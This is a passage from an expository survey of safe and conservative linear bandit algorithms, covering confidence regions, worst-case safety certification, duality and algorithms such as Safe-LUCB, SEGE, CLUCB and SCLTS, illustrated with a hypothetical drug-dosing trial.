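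If most entries of the parameter are zero, an agent can do better than least squares. *Online-to-Confidence-Set Conversions and Application to Sparse Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2012) shows how to turn the predictions of any online method for linear prediction with squared error into a confidence region. The method can be one that exploits sparsity, such as the online LASSO.

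Such improvements have a limit. Ben Yahmed and colleagues report that Lattimore proved in 2023 that the continuous-time counterpart of the self-normalised bound cannot in general be improved when measurements are chosen adaptively. The region of Flynn and colleagues is smaller in practice, but their worst-case regret bound still grows like $d\sqrt{T}\ln T$, the same rate as the 2011 bound. For curved sets of strategies, Ben Yahmed and colleagues improve this regret bound by a factor of $\sqrt{\ln T}$, up to smaller factors. They keep the standard radius and get the improvement by analysing more closely which directions the agent explores.

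## How a confidence region certifies that a strategy is safe

A strategy passes the safety test if the largest cost it could have under any parameter in the confidence region is within the limit. The strategies that pass form the certified set,

$$\mathcal{G}_t = \left\{ x \in \mathcal{X} : \max_{c \in \mathcal{C}_t} \langle c, x \rangle \le \gamma \right\} .$$

*The Impact of the Geometric Properties of the Constraint Set* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) calls $\mathcal{G}_t$ a "conservative inner approximation" of the set of truly safe strategies. The agent can compute $\mathcal{G}_t$ from its own records, but it cannot compute the truly safe set because that set depends on the unknown $c^*$.

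### The largest cost over an ellipsoid

For the least-squares ellipsoid, the largest cost has a simple formula. Every parameter in the region has the form $c = \hat c_t + \beta_t V_t^{-1/2} u$ for some vector $u$ of length at most 1, so

$$\langle c, x \rangle = \langle \hat c_t, x \rangle + \beta_t \langle u, V_t^{-1/2} x \rangle .$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last inner product is at most the length of $V_t^{-1/2} x$, and it reaches that value when $u$ points in the same direction. Therefore

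$$\max_{c \in \mathcal{C}_t} \langle c, x \rangle = \langle \hat c_t, x \rangle + \beta_t \lVert x \rVert_{V_t^{-1}} .$$

This is the estimated cost plus a margin. The margin is large for strategies that point in directions the agent has rarely measured.

Suppose the doctor runs a new trial with two other drugs, again called A and B, and ends up with the same design matrix as before, $V = \mathrm{diag}(100, 25)$. We round the radius up to 2. The estimated cost parameter is $(0.3, 0.5)$ and the limit is 0.6. She is considering a mild mixture, $(0.6, 0.4)$, and a strong mixture, $(0.4, 0.6)$, which contains more of the more toxic drug B. For the mild mixture,

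$$0.6 \cdot 0.3 + 0.4 \cdot 0.5 + 2 \sqrt{\frac{0.36}{100} + \frac{0.16}{25}} = 0.38 + 2 \cdot 0.1 = 0.58 ,$$

which is below the limit, so the region certifies it. The strong mixture has an estimated cost of 0.42, also well below the limit, but its margin is $2\sqrt{0.0016 + 0.0144} \approx 0.25$. Its largest cost is about 0.67, and it fails.

The strong mixture may still be safe even though it fails the test. Across the parameters in the region, its cost ranges from 0.17 to 0.67. Some of those parameters put the cost above the limit, so the region alone cannot guarantee that the mixture is safe.

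The worst parameter in the ellipse is $(0.42, 0.82)$ for the mild mixture and about $(0.36, 0.88)$ for the strong one. If the doctor planned for the worst value of each coefficient separately, 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B, the mild mixture would have a cost of 0.66 and be rejected for exceeding the limit. That rejection would be needless, because the ellipse excludes the case where both coefficients take those values at once.

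### One event covers all rounds

The proof that certified choices are safe takes only a few lines. Let $E$ be the event that $c^* \in \mathcal{C}_t$ for all $t$, which has probability at least $1 - \delta$. In round $t$ the agent picks $x_t$ from $\mathcal{G}_{t-1}$, the set it computed from the earlier rounds. If $E$ occurs, then

$$\langle c^*, x_t \rangle \le \max_{c \in \mathcal{C}_{t-1}} \langle c, x_t \rangle \le \gamma .$$

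The same event $E$ gives this inequality in every round. So with probability at least $1 - \delta$, no round breaks the limit.

This argument does not depend on the number of strategies, so a single region for the parameter lets the doctor certify infinitely many mixtures at no extra risk. If she instead tested 1,000 mixtures one by one, each with its own 95 percent interval, she should expect about 50 of the intervals to miss the truth. She can choose any mixture from the certified set, whether by taking the one with the highest estimated relief, drawing lots, or letting the patient decide.

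If $E$ occurs, every earlier region also contains the true parameter, so a strategy that passes the test in round 50 is still safe even if it fails the test in round 60. The agent can therefore keep a list of every strategy it has certified. It can also play any weighted average of strategies on the list, because the expected cost of a weighted average is the same weighted average of the expected costs.

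The probability $1 - \delta$ applies to the whole procedure, not to a single certificate. An unsafe strategy has at most a $\delta$ chance of ever passing, but this does not mean that a strategy that has passed is safe with probability $1 - \delta$. For example, in a trial where every mixture except the baseline is unsafe, any certificate for a new mixture is wrong, although such certificates are rare.

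### Several limits at once

A treatment may have to stay within separate limits for liver damage, nausea and blood pressure. In *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (2026), a strategy counts as safe only if it satisfies all $m$ constraints. The agent then needs one region for each cost parameter $c^{(i)}$, and all of the regions have to be valid together. If region $i$ fails with probability at most $\delta_i$, then

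$$\Pr(\text{some region fails}) \le \sum_{i=1}^m \delta_i ,$$

so it is enough for the $\delta_i$ to add up to $\delta$. This holds even if the side effects are strongly correlated. Hutchinson and colleagues give each constraint the same share, $\delta / m$. The agent could give a larger share to a limit that it expects to matter most, but it should fix the shares before it sees the data.

Splitting $\delta$ across the constraints enlarges the radius only slightly, because $\delta$ enters the radius only through $\log(1/\delta)$ under a square root. In the previous section's worked example, with $\delta = 0.05$, the radius rises from 1.93 for one constraint to 2.07 for ten and 2.31 for a thousand. Extra constraints don't require extra patients if each patient yields a score for every side effect.

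Having several limits can also reduce utility in a less obvious way, through the shape of the safe set. Hutchinson and colleagues study a general version of the problem in which the strategy produces a vector of responses, such as several side effects, that must stay inside a known set. The agent knows the response only up to an error, so it has to keep a whole ball around its estimate inside the set, and the ball does not fit into a narrow corner. They define the sharpness of a set as the greatest distance from any point of the set to the nearest point whose surrounding ball of radius $\Delta$ still lies inside. Sharpness is $\Delta$ for a disc and about $1.41 \Delta$ for a square, and a corner with an angle of 30 degrees raises it to about $3.86 \Delta$. The best safe strategy often lies in a corner, where two limits bind at once, and the same error then reduces utility more if the corner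 is narrower. Hutchinson and colleagues prove sublinear regret for a class of sets that includes all convex ones. In their simulations, sharpness also affected how well the algorithm did.

### How safe strategies certify untried ones

The doctor can certify the strong mixture without giving it to anyone. Because the cost is linear, every patient on the mild mixture also shrinks the margin of the strong one. Write $x$ for the mild mixture and $x'$ for the strong one. After $n$ more patients on $x$ the design matrix is $V + n x x^\top$, and the Sherman–Morrison formula for its inverse gives

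$$\lVert x' \rVert^2_{(V + n x x^\top)^{-1}} = \lVert x' \rVert^2_{V^{-1}} - \frac{n \left( x'^\top V^{-1} x \right)^2}{1 + n \lVert x \rVert^2_{V^{-1}}} = 0.016 - \frac{0.000144\, n}{1 + 0.01\, n} .$$

The strong mixture has an estimated cost of 0.42, so its margin can be at most 0.18. With a radius of 2, the squared norm must fall to $0.09^2 = 0.0081$. If the estimate and the radius stay as they are, this happens after 122 patients.

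In a real trial, both the radius and the estimate would change. With the noise scale and $\delta$ of the earlier example, the radius would grow by about 0.03 over this period, which raises the number of patients needed to 130. The estimate could move in either direction, so the certificate might come earlier or later. If the strong mixture is unsafe, its bound stays above 0.6 as long as the region contains the true parameter, however many patients the doctor treats.

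How fast the margin shrinks depends on which safe strategy the doctor uses. A full unit of A alone is safe too, with a bound of 0.5, but giving it to more patients would never certify the strong mixture, because the uncertainty about B is enough by itself to keep that mixture's bound at 0.66 or more. A reduced dose of the strong mixture works better. At 89 percent of the full dose, its bound is just under 0.6, so she can prescribe it at once and certify the full dose after 77 patients instead of 122.

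### Regions with flat sides

Some confidence regions are polytopes, which are sets defined by a list of linear inequalities. The agent may already know facts that add inequalities to this list, such as that no coefficient is negative or that drug B is at least as toxic as drug A. The agent can also replace an ellipsoid with a polytope that encloses it. The polytope contains the true parameter whenever the ellipsoid does, so it is valid with at least the same probability.

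Write the region as $\mathcal{C} = \{ c : Hc \le h \}$, with one row of $H$ and one entry of $h$ for each inequality. The requirement that $\langle c, x \rangle \le \gamma$ for every $c \in \mathcal{C}$ looks like infinitely many conditions. Linear-programming duality replaces them with a finite list. The strategy $x$ passes if there are multipliers $y$, one for each inequality, with

$$H^\top y = x, \qquad y \ge 0, \qquad \langle h, y \rangle \le \gamma .$$

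To see that such multipliers are sufficient, take any $c$ in the region. Then

$$\langle c, x \rangle = \langle c, H^\top y \rangle = \langle Hc, y \rangle \le \langle h, y \rangle \le \gamma ,$$

where the first inequality holds because no multiplier is negative. In other words, one adds up the inequalities that describe the region, each weighted by its multiplier, and the sum is the safety limit for $x$. Strong duality provides the converse. If the region is not empty and the largest cost over it is finite, then the smallest possible value of $\langle h, y \rangle$ equals that largest cost, so every strategy that passes the worst-case test has suitable multipliers.

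The doctor's ellipse lies inside the polygon given by

$$c_A \le 0.5, \qquad c_B \le 0.9, \qquad c_A + c_B \le 1.25 .$$

(She could add lower limits, but they make no difference here because doses are never negative.) For the mild mixture, she multiplies the first inequality by 0.2 and the third by 0.4, then adds them. The left-hand sides add up to $0.6 c_A + 0.4 c_B$, which is the cost of the mild mixture. The right-hand sides add up to $0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6$, which is exactly the limit, so the mixture passes. No multipliers work for the strong mixture, because the pair $(0.35, 0.9)$ satisfies all three inequalities and gives that mixture a cost of 0.68, which is above the limit.

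The polygon is a little larger than the ellipse, so the bounds rise from 0.58 to 0.60 and from 0.67 to 0.68. But the polygon would let a hospital's safety board check the result by hand using only the three inequalities and the multipliers 0.2, 0 and 0.4, without the doctor's software or design matrix. This check shows only that the limit follows from the region. Whether the region contains the true parameter depends on the noise and the linear model, which the board cannot check with arithmetic.

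Duality also makes it easier to search for good strategies. The conditions are linear in $x$ and $y$ together, so if the set of permitted strategies is itself a polytope, one linear program finds the certified strategy with the highest utility under any given utility parameter. It needs one multiplier for each side of the region. Checking the cost at each corner instead could take far more work, since a box for 20 coefficients has 40 sides but more than a million corners. If the region is an ellipsoid, the test is a convex constraint that standard solvers handle directly.

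### Pessimism about cost, optimism about utility

The agent still has to choose among the certified strategies. The usual rule is pessimistic about cost and optimistic about utility. If $\mathcal{U}_t$ is a confidence region for the utility parameter, the agent plays

$$x_t \in \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{G}_{t-1}} \ \max_{\theta \in \mathcal{U}_{t-1}} \langle \theta, x \rangle .$$

If the doctor overestimates the relief that a mixture brings, a few patients get less relief than they could have had, and she can use their scores to correct the estimate. But if she underestimates its toxicity, she harms them. Pessimism about utility would also slow learning. Well-tested strategies have narrow margins, so they look best when judged by their worst case, and the agent might never try a better one.

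Suppose the estimated utility parameter in the doctor's trial is $(0.4, 0.7)$, also with a radius of 2. Four of her options then compare as follows.

| Doses of A and B | Estimated cost | Largest cost in region | Certified | Highest utility in region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.30 | 0.50 | yes | 0.60 |
| (0, 0.6) | 0.30 | 0.54 | yes | 0.66 |
| Mild mixture (0.6, 0.4) | 0.38 | 0.58 | yes | 0.72 |
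| Strong mixture (0.4, 0.6) | 0.42 | 0.67 | no | 0.83 |

An optimistic agent would choose the strong mixture if there were no cost limit, but with the limit it chooses the mild one. If these four were the only options and the estimates and radii stayed fixed, it would keep choosing the mild mixture for 122 patients, until the strong mixture passed the test. It would then switch, because the highest possible utility is 0.76 for the strong mixture and 0.65 for the mild one. So in this case the agent expands the certified set without planning to.

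Pessimism about cost may exclude the best strategy $x^*$ from the certified set, which creates a gap in the usual proof of low regret. The proof for ordinary linear bandits relies on $x^*$ being among the options, because the optimistic estimate of the chosen strategy's utility must then be at least as high as the true utility of $x^*$. *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2020) uses confidence regions with different radii for utility and cost, multiplying each radius by its own constant of at least 1, and presents this as its main innovation.

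A simple case shows how a larger utility radius closes the gap. Suppose that doing nothing is permitted and has zero cost and zero utility, that the agent may scale down any strategy, and that both regions have radius $\beta$ and the same design matrix. Let $u^*$ be the utility of $x^*$, and let $w = \lVert x^* \rVert_{V^{-1}}$. If the cost region contains the truth, the estimated cost of $x^*$ is at most $\gamma + \beta w$, so its largest cost in the region is at most $\gamma + 2 \beta w$. The agent can therefore certify a scaled-down version $\rho x^*$ with

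$$\rho = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + 2 \beta w} .$$

Scaling down loses utility, and a wider utility region has to make up for the loss. If the agent multiplies the utility radius by $\alpha$, the optimistic utility of $\rho x^*$ is at least $\rho \left( u^* + (\alpha - 1) \beta w \right)$. A little algebra shows that this is at least $u^*$ if

$$\alpha \ge 1 + \frac{2 u^*}{\gamma} .$$

With this factor, some certified strategy always looks at least as good as $x^*$ really is, so the usual proof bounds the regret in round $t$ by $(\alpha + 1)\, \beta \lVert x_t \rVert_{V_{t-1}^{-1}}$. These norms shrink as the agent measures more, and their sum over $T$ rounds grows only like $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors.

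Here $\gamma$ is the slack in the safety limit when the agent does nothing, and $u^*$ is the utility it gives up by doing nothing, so $u^*/\gamma$ is the utility given up per unit of slack. With $\gamma = 0.6$ and $u^* = 0.6$, the factor $\alpha$ is 3. If the limit is a tenth as high, $\alpha$ is 21. The agent does not know $u^*$ in advance, but an upper bound on it is enough.

Computing the optimistic choice can be harder than testing for safety. If the utility region is an ellipsoid, the agent has to maximise a convex function, which may have many local maxima. The agent can avoid this by enclosing the ellipsoid in a polytope with few corners, because the highest utility over a polytope always occurs at a corner. It then solves one linear program per corner and keeps the best result. In $d$ dimensions, $2d$ corners are enough, but the region may become up to $\sqrt{d}$ times as wide. For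 the cost region, a polytope with few sides is better.

The problem is simpler if the agent chooses only how much of something to give. In the one-dimensional model of *Safety by Design*, the safe doses form an interval between 0 and 1. Pessimism then means picking the cost parameter in the region that makes the upper end of that interval as low as possible.

An agent can also be optimistic about cost and allow every strategy that would be safe under *some* parameter in the region. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* uses this doubly optimistic approach to avoid the strong assumptions that pessimism requires. In the doctor's trial, this approach would permit a full unit of both drugs, which has an estimated cost of 0.8, because the region contains parameters under which the cost is only 0.35. The true cost could still exceed the limit, so the approach is unsuitable for an agent that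 must meet a hard constraint.

### What the agent can certify before it has data

Before the first patient, the doctor knows only the bound $S$ on the length of $c^*$, so she can certify only strategies with $\lVert x \rVert \le \gamma / S$. With $S = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.6$, she can certify half a unit of A with 0.3 units of B, which has length 0.58. The mild mixture has length 0.72, so she can't certify it without data.

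If withholding treatment is not an option and every permitted treatment has a length above 0.6, the certified set is empty at the start. The proof above would still be correct, but without a safe baseline the agent would have no treatment it could choose.

Hutchinson and colleagues assume that the initial certified set has a nonempty interior, so it contains a ball of some radius $r$. Their algorithm first explores by drawing strategies at random from the initial set, then switches to the optimistic rule. In one of their sampling schemes, the agent starts from the centre of the ball and moves a distance of $r/2$ in a random direction. Each round then adds on average at least $r^2 / (4d)$ to the design matrix in every direction. For two drugs and $r = 1/8$ this is $1/512$, so the agent needs about 512 rounds to gain as much information in the least explored direction as one round with a full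 unit of a single drug would give about that drug. Halving $r$ quadruples that number. An agent with little slack therefore learns very slowly at first, although it can make larger changes once its certified set has grown.

A safety guarantee may not cover every action the agent takes. Fereydounian, Mokhtari and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Learning under Uncertain Objectives and Constraints*, start from a known safe point and optimise over a polytope whose sides are all unknown, including the limits themselves. (They estimate the limits by attaching a constant entry of $-1$ to each strategy.) At every step, their method measures the constraints at $2d$ points around the current one, updates the estimated polytope, and moves part of the way towards the point that looks best. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, all the points it moves to are safe. But the measurement points need only lie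 within a chosen distance of the safe set, so they may slightly exceed the limits. That may be acceptable when the measurements are test runs of a machine, but the paper also mentions the search for drug combinations as an application, where the measurements would be made on patients.

### Separating feedback from safety

The safety proof uses only the cost region. If the region for the utility parameter does not contain the true value, the agent may choose poorly and its regret may rise, but it still stays within the limits. One can therefore replace the linear utility with a quite different objective and keep the certificate. In online convex optimisation, for example, the agent faces a convex loss function that may change from round to round. *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints* combines this problem with noisy measurements of linear constraints and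 a safe baseline, and reaches a regret of order $T^{2/3}$ without breaking the constraints, with high probability. Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh, in *Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints*, lower this to $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, under the same assumptions. Over a million rounds, this reduces the regret from order 10,000 to order 1,000.

*A General Framework for Safe Decision Making* (Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues, 2022) treats safety separately from feedback. In each round, the agent must optimise a linear objective and satisfy a linear safety constraint. The framework requires only estimators of the objective and the cost function, whatever feedback they are built from. Its algorithm, BAN-SOLO, resembles the optimistic methods above and uses tools from convex duality to manage exploration while satisfying the constraint. BAN-SOLO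 has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ and plays safely with high probability at each iteration.

In game theory, the framework applies to normal-form games, in which the players choose their moves simultaneously, and to sequential decision problems, in which an agent makes several choices in a row. In both, the expected payoff is linear in the agent's strategy if one writes the strategy in a suitable form, but the agent may observe very different things in each.

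Besides an estimator that is right on average, the worst-case test requires a bound on the estimator's error that holds in every round and for every strategy the agent might certify. The agent has to derive this bound from whatever it observes.

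## Safety judged from the reward signal alone

An agent can certify actions as safe without measuring their safety directly if it knows how safety depends on reward. Amani and colleagues consider a grid operator that tries to influence electricity demand without knowing how customers will respond. The customers' response determines both the operator's expenses and the load on its lines. If the operator knows how demand translates into load, it can use what it learns about customers from its expenses to work out which actions the grid can handle.

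### A known link between reward and cost

In this model, the safety limit is

$$\langle \theta^*, Bx \rangle \le \gamma ,$$

where the agent knows the matrix $B$ and the limit $\gamma$ but not the utility parameter $\theta^*$. The cost parameter is therefore $B^\top \theta^*$, and the agent has only one vector to learn.

Suppose the doctor of the first example stops measuring toxicity. She knows from pharmacology that drug A causes 0.5 points of toxicity for each point of relief, and drug B causes 0.8. The matrix $B$ is then $\mathrm{diag}(0.5, 0.8)$, and the true relief coefficients $(2, 5)$ imply the toxicities $(1, 4)$, as before. If her relief scores place the coefficient of A between 1.6 and 2.4 and that of B between 4.5 and 5.5, the drugs' toxicities per unit are at most 1.2 and 4.4. If the toxicity limit is 3 and she gives a full unit of A, she can add up to about 0.41 units of B.

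The confidence region is the usual ellipsoid for $\theta^*$, computed from strategies and utility scores alone. The matrix enters only when the agent tests a strategy for safety:

$$\langle \hat\theta_t, Bx \rangle + \beta_t \lVert Bx \rVert_{V_t^{-1}} \le \gamma .$$

Playing $x$ measures $\theta^*$ in the direction $x$, but the cost of $x$ depends on $\theta^*$ in the direction $Bx$. If the matrix $B$ swapped the two entries of a vector, the agent could use relief scores from patients on treatment A to estimate the toxicity of treatment B, but not that of treatment A. An agent that plays only actions that look good may therefore never collect the evidence it needs to certify that a better action is safe.

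### Random strategies first

Safe-LUCB, the algorithm of Amani and colleagues, starts with $T'$ rounds of random play. It draws strategies from the set $\lVert Bx \rVert \le \gamma / S$, where every strategy is safe for any parameter of length at most $S$. It then follows the optimistic rule inside the certified set.

The right length for the first phase depends on the safety gap, which is the distance between the limit and the cost of the best safe strategy:

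$$\Delta = \gamma - \langle \theta^*, Bx^* \rangle .$$

It differs from the slack of the baseline, which is always $\gamma$ here because the baseline is to do nothing.

In each round of the second phase, the regret has two parts. One comes from errors in the estimated utility of the strategy played, and it adds up to order $\sqrt{T}$ as in ordinary linear bandits. Amani and colleagues call the other part the "regret of safety". It arises while the certified set excludes $x^*$, which passes the test once the margin $2\beta_t \lVert Bx^* \rVert_{V_t^{-1}}$ is no larger than $\Delta$. Random play shrinks the margin in every direction. Let $\lambda_-$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $x x^\top$ over the random strategies, $L$ the maximum length of a strategy, and $\lVert B \rVert$ the largest factor by which $B$ stretches a vector. Then a first phase of about

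$$T' = \frac{8 L^2 \lVert B \rVert^2 \beta_T^2}{\lambda_- \Delta^2}$$

rounds is enough, with high probability, to keep $x^*$ in the certified set from then on. Half the gap requires a first phase four times as long. Since $\beta_T^2$ grows like $\log T$, so does $T'$, and the total regret is of order $\sqrt{T} \log T$.

If $\Delta = 0$, the test can exclude $x^*$ for as long as any uncertainty about its cost remains. The agent can still play a scaled-down version of $x^*$, which loses utility of order $1/\sqrt{T'}$ in each round. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the two phases together cost

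$$T' + \frac{T}{\sqrt{T'}} .$$

A long first phase wastes rounds on random play, and a short one leaves the certified set too small. The total regret from these two effects is lowest when $T'$ is of order $T^{2/3}$, and it is then also of order $T^{2/3}$.

On a convex set of strategies, the gap is positive only when $x^*$ would be the best strategy even without the limit. If some unsafe strategy had a higher utility than $x^*$, and $x^*$ lay strictly below the limit, the agent could move a little way towards that strategy and gain utility while staying safe, so $x^*$ would not be the best safe strategy. The fast rate therefore applies only when someone who knew $\theta^*$ could ignore the limit. It does not cover the doctor's problem, because her best mixture has a toxicity of exactly 3.

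A finite list of strategies is more favourable, since the best safe one rarely lies exactly on the limit. If A comes in full units and B in tablets of 0.4 units, the doctor's best safe treatment is one unit of A and one tablet of B, with a toxicity of 2.6 and a gap of 0.4. Her regret is then measured against that treatment, which brings 4 points of relief instead of 4.5. Amani and colleagues extend the $\sqrt{T}$ rate to finite lists that change from round to round, provided the gap is positive in every round and each list contains strategies safe enough for the random phase.

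They left open whether any algorithm can achieve regret of lower order than $T^{2/3}$ when the gap is zero. A year later, Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, stated that a modified version of their optimistic algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{T} \log T$ in this setting. So a zero gap does not seem to be a fundamental obstacle to lower regret, though the gap matters a great deal for Safe-LUCB.

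### What the random phase achieves in simulation

One simulation by Amani and colleagues shows what happens without the random phase. The strategies are pairs of numbers between $-1$ and 1, and the agent minimises an expected loss with parameter $(0.9, 0.044)$. The limit is 0.9 and the link is

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 1.8 \\ 1.8 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The best strategy, $(-1, -1)$, has a constraint value of about $-2.26$, which leaves a gap of about 3.16 below the limit. Safe-LUCB played randomly for 1,054 of its 100,000 rounds and had certified the best strategy as safe by the end of that phase. A version without random play had not certified it after 50,000 rounds and had much higher regret.

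The off-diagonal entries of $B$ probably explain this failure. Before the agent has any data, the certified strategy with the lowest expected loss is about $(-0.55, 0.27)$, whose second entry has the wrong sign. An agent that immediately seeks low losses starts near that point and learns rather little about $\theta^*$ in the direction $(-2.4, -2.2)$, on which the cost of the best strategy depends.

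The agent needs to know the gap, or a lower bound on it, to choose such a short first phase. Otherwise it has to assume $\Delta = 0$, for which the formula gives roughly 20,000 rounds in this example. Amani and colleagues propose a variant called GSLUCB, which computes a lower bound on the gap during the random phase and ends the phase once it is long enough for that bound. They tested it on 20 random problems with 15 strategies in four dimensions. Its average regret was well below Safe-LUCB's with an assumed gap of zero and close to Safe-LUCB's with the true gap. They do not prove a better regret bound for it, and computing the lower bound is difficult unless the list of strategies is finite.

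### Safety as earning enough

Several designs need no constraint matrix because they define safety as earning enough reward. The constraint becomes a floor, $\langle \theta^*, x \rangle \ge b$, so the cost is the negative of the reward. If the baseline is strictly above the floor, the difficult case of Safe-LUCB, where the safety gap is zero, cannot occur, because the best strategy earns at least as much as the baseline. However, doing nothing is no longer safe when the floor is positive, so the agent needs a baseline that earns enough to meet it.

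Suppose the doctor's standard mixture gives 3.25 points of relief and she sets the floor at 80 percent of that, or 2.6. She considers a new mixture with an estimated relief of 5, but the confidence region allows anything from 2 to 8.

Khezeli and Bitar would not let her prescribe it, because its worst case is below the floor. Their algorithm, SEGE, explores with mixtures

$$x_t = (1 - \rho)\, x^{\text{safe}}_t + \rho\, u_t ,$$

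where $u_t$ is a random strategy and $\rho$ is small enough that even a bad $u_t$ cannot use up the margin above the floor. At first $x^{\text{safe}}_t$ is the baseline. Later it is the strategy with the highest worst-case reward over the region, once that reward is at least the baseline's known reward. Exploration therefore moves to better treatments as the evidence improves.

SEGE exploits by playing the strategy that is best under its estimate, without any optimism. It does this only when the worst case of that strategy meets the floor and the smallest eigenvalue of the design matrix is at least $c\sqrt{t}$, where $c$ is a chosen constant. The set of strategies is an ellipsoid, and on its curved boundary the regret of the estimated best strategy is proportional to the squared estimation error. Under the eigenvalue condition, this squared error is of order $\log t / \sqrt{t}$, so the regret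 from exploitation over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{T} \log T$. Maintaining the condition takes only about $\sqrt{T}$ rounds of exploration, so the total regret is also of order $\sqrt{T} \log T$. Without optimism, the agent also avoids having to search for the most optimistic strategy, which is NP-hard in general.

In 2017, Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, had used the looser constraint of conservative bandits, with $1 - \alpha$ as the fraction of the baseline's total reward that the agent must always have earned. Their algorithm, CLUCB, plays the optimistic strategy $x$ if

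$$\sum_{s \in \text{baseline rounds}} r_s + \min_{\theta \in \mathcal{U}_{t-1}} \langle \theta, z + x \rangle \ \ge\ (1 - \alpha) \sum_{s=1}^{t} r_s ,$$

and otherwise plays the baseline. Here $r_s$ is the baseline's known expected reward in round $s$, $\mathcal{U}_{t-1}$ is the region for the utility parameter, and $z$ is the sum of all strategies from earlier optimistic rounds.

With $\alpha = 0.2$, each patient on the standard mixture earns the doctor 0.65 points of credit. The new mixture could fall short of 2.6 by 0.6 points, so she can prescribe it to the second patient. After four patients on the standard mixture, she could give the fifth a mixture that might bring no relief at all. This is acceptable for a company that tests recommendations on its web traffic and worries about its total loss, but it is harder to defend in medicine, where the fifth patient would bear the loss.

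The minimum in the CLUCB test applies to the whole sum $z + x$, so the same parameter is used for every optimistic round. Suppose the agent has played one strategy of length 1 in $m$ optimistic rounds. The uncertainty about its total reward is $\beta m / \sqrt{\lambda + m}$, which grows only like $\sqrt{m}$. If the strategy does better than the floor, its credit grows like $m$ and eventually always exceeds the uncertainty. Kazerouni and colleagues prove that the number of baseline rounds stays below a constant that does not depend on $T$, so being conservative adds only a constant to the regret.

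The proven constant is very large, however. With four dimensions, noise and parameter bounds of 1, a penalty of 1, a baseline reward of at least 0.5, $\alpha = 0.1$ and no known lower bound on the baseline's shortfall, it is about 2.9 million rounds, which must then be multiplied by a squared logarithm. CLUCB did much better in simulations with 100 strategies in four dimensions, averaged over 1,000 runs. Within 40,000 rounds, it left its conservative phase and approached the regret of the unconstrained algorithm. It met the constraint for every $\alpha$ tested, while the unconstrained algorithm violated it in a considerable share of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when $\alpha$ was small.

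Khezeli and Bitar compared the two kinds of constraint. The strategies formed a disc of radius 1 around $(1, 1)$, and the parameter was $(0.6, 0.8)$. The baseline's reward was 2.24 out of a possible 2.4, and the floor was 1.79. SEGE stayed above the floor throughout all 250 runs. CLUCB fell below it early, as its constraint permits, and in return its regret grew more slowly at first.

### When to stop being conservative

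Moradipari and colleagues keep the floor in every round but need far fewer conservative rounds than SEGE. Their main algorithm, SCLTS, draws a random parameter near the estimate and plays the certified strategy that is best under it, a method known as Thompson sampling. It does this only if some strategy passes the test and the smallest eigenvalue of the design matrix satisfies

$$\lambda_{\min}(V_t) \ge \left( \frac{2 L \beta_t}{\kappa + \alpha r_b} \right)^2 ,$$

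where $r_b$ is the baseline's reward and $\kappa$ is a known lower bound on how far the baseline falls short of the best strategy. (If nothing is known, $\kappa = 0$ will do.) Otherwise it mixes the baseline with a small random vector, as SEGE does.

This condition follows from the same reasoning as the first phase of Safe-LUCB. The best strategy exceeds the floor by at least $\kappa + \alpha r_b$, so it passes the test when twice its margin of uncertainty is at most that amount. The threshold grows only like $\log t$, compared with $\sqrt{t}$ for SEGE, so SCLTS needs only about $\log T$ conservative rounds, compared with the $\sqrt{T}$ allowed in the SEGE proof. The bound on conservative rounds still grows quickly as the floor gets stricter. With $\kappa = 0$, halving $\alpha$ multiplies its leading term by 16, because the random steps have to be half as large and the gap to resolve is half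 as wide.

In an example with parameter $(0.5, 0.4)$ and baseline $(0.6, 0.5)$, the baseline earns 0.5 and the floor is 0.4. The conservative rounds at the start earned about 0.475, and rewards rose later without falling below the floor. Over 100 random problems, SEGE's regret grew faster than SCLTS's at the start and varied much more from problem to problem.

If the baseline's reward is itself uncertain, the agent can require a new strategy's worst-case reward to be at least $1 - \alpha$ times the baseline's best-case reward. If the doctor knew only that her standard mixture brings between 3 and 3.5 points of relief, her floor would rise from 2.6 to 2.8. Moradipari and colleagues show that this precaution changes their bound on conservative rounds only by a constant factor, and Kazerouni and colleagues obtain the same growth rate of regret for a version of CLUCB that uses it.

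### Sharing information between tasks

*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (Lin and Moothedath, 2026) considers an agent that learns $K$ similar tasks together, such as treating different groups of patients. Each task has its own parameter and its own floor in every round. All $K$ parameters are combinations of the same $r$ unknown vectors, with $r$ much smaller than the dimension $d$, so data from one task help to estimate the parameters of the others.

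The regret bound is of order $\sqrt{rKT}$, compared with $Kd\sqrt{T}$ for learning each task separately. With $K = 100$ tasks, $d = 100$ dimensions and $r = 2$, the bounds are about $14\sqrt{T}$ and $10{,}000\sqrt{T}$, up to constants and logarithms.

Their algorithm mixes baseline and random strategies in a first block of rounds, then plays whichever strategy is best under the current estimate. It no longer tests each strategy against a confidence region. A theorem guarantees that the later choices meet the floor if every block contains enough data to make the estimation error small compared with $\kappa + \alpha r_b$. The amount needed depends on properties of the unknown parameters, such as how evenly they use the $r$ shared vectors, so the agent cannot confirm from its own records that it has reached the point where testing is unnecessary.

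The proof also assumes that the strategy vectors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Lin and Moothedath acknowledge that this is restrictive after the first block, when the agent picks the strategies with the highest estimated reward. The regret bound depends on the same assumption. In the proof sketch, the bound on the estimation error in later blocks does not shrink with the number of rounds, and the $\sqrt{T}$ growth comes from treating the vectors as Gaussian. The regret bound is therefore less convincing than those for single tasks.

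In experiments on synthetic data and on film ratings from the MovieLens data set, the algorithm never went below the floor. SCLTS, run on each task separately, did not go below it either but had higher regret. Two methods that ignored the floor had lower regret but went below it many times. The conditions were favourable, though, because the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.001 and all tasks in the MovieLens experiment had the same parameter.

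### When the link is wrong

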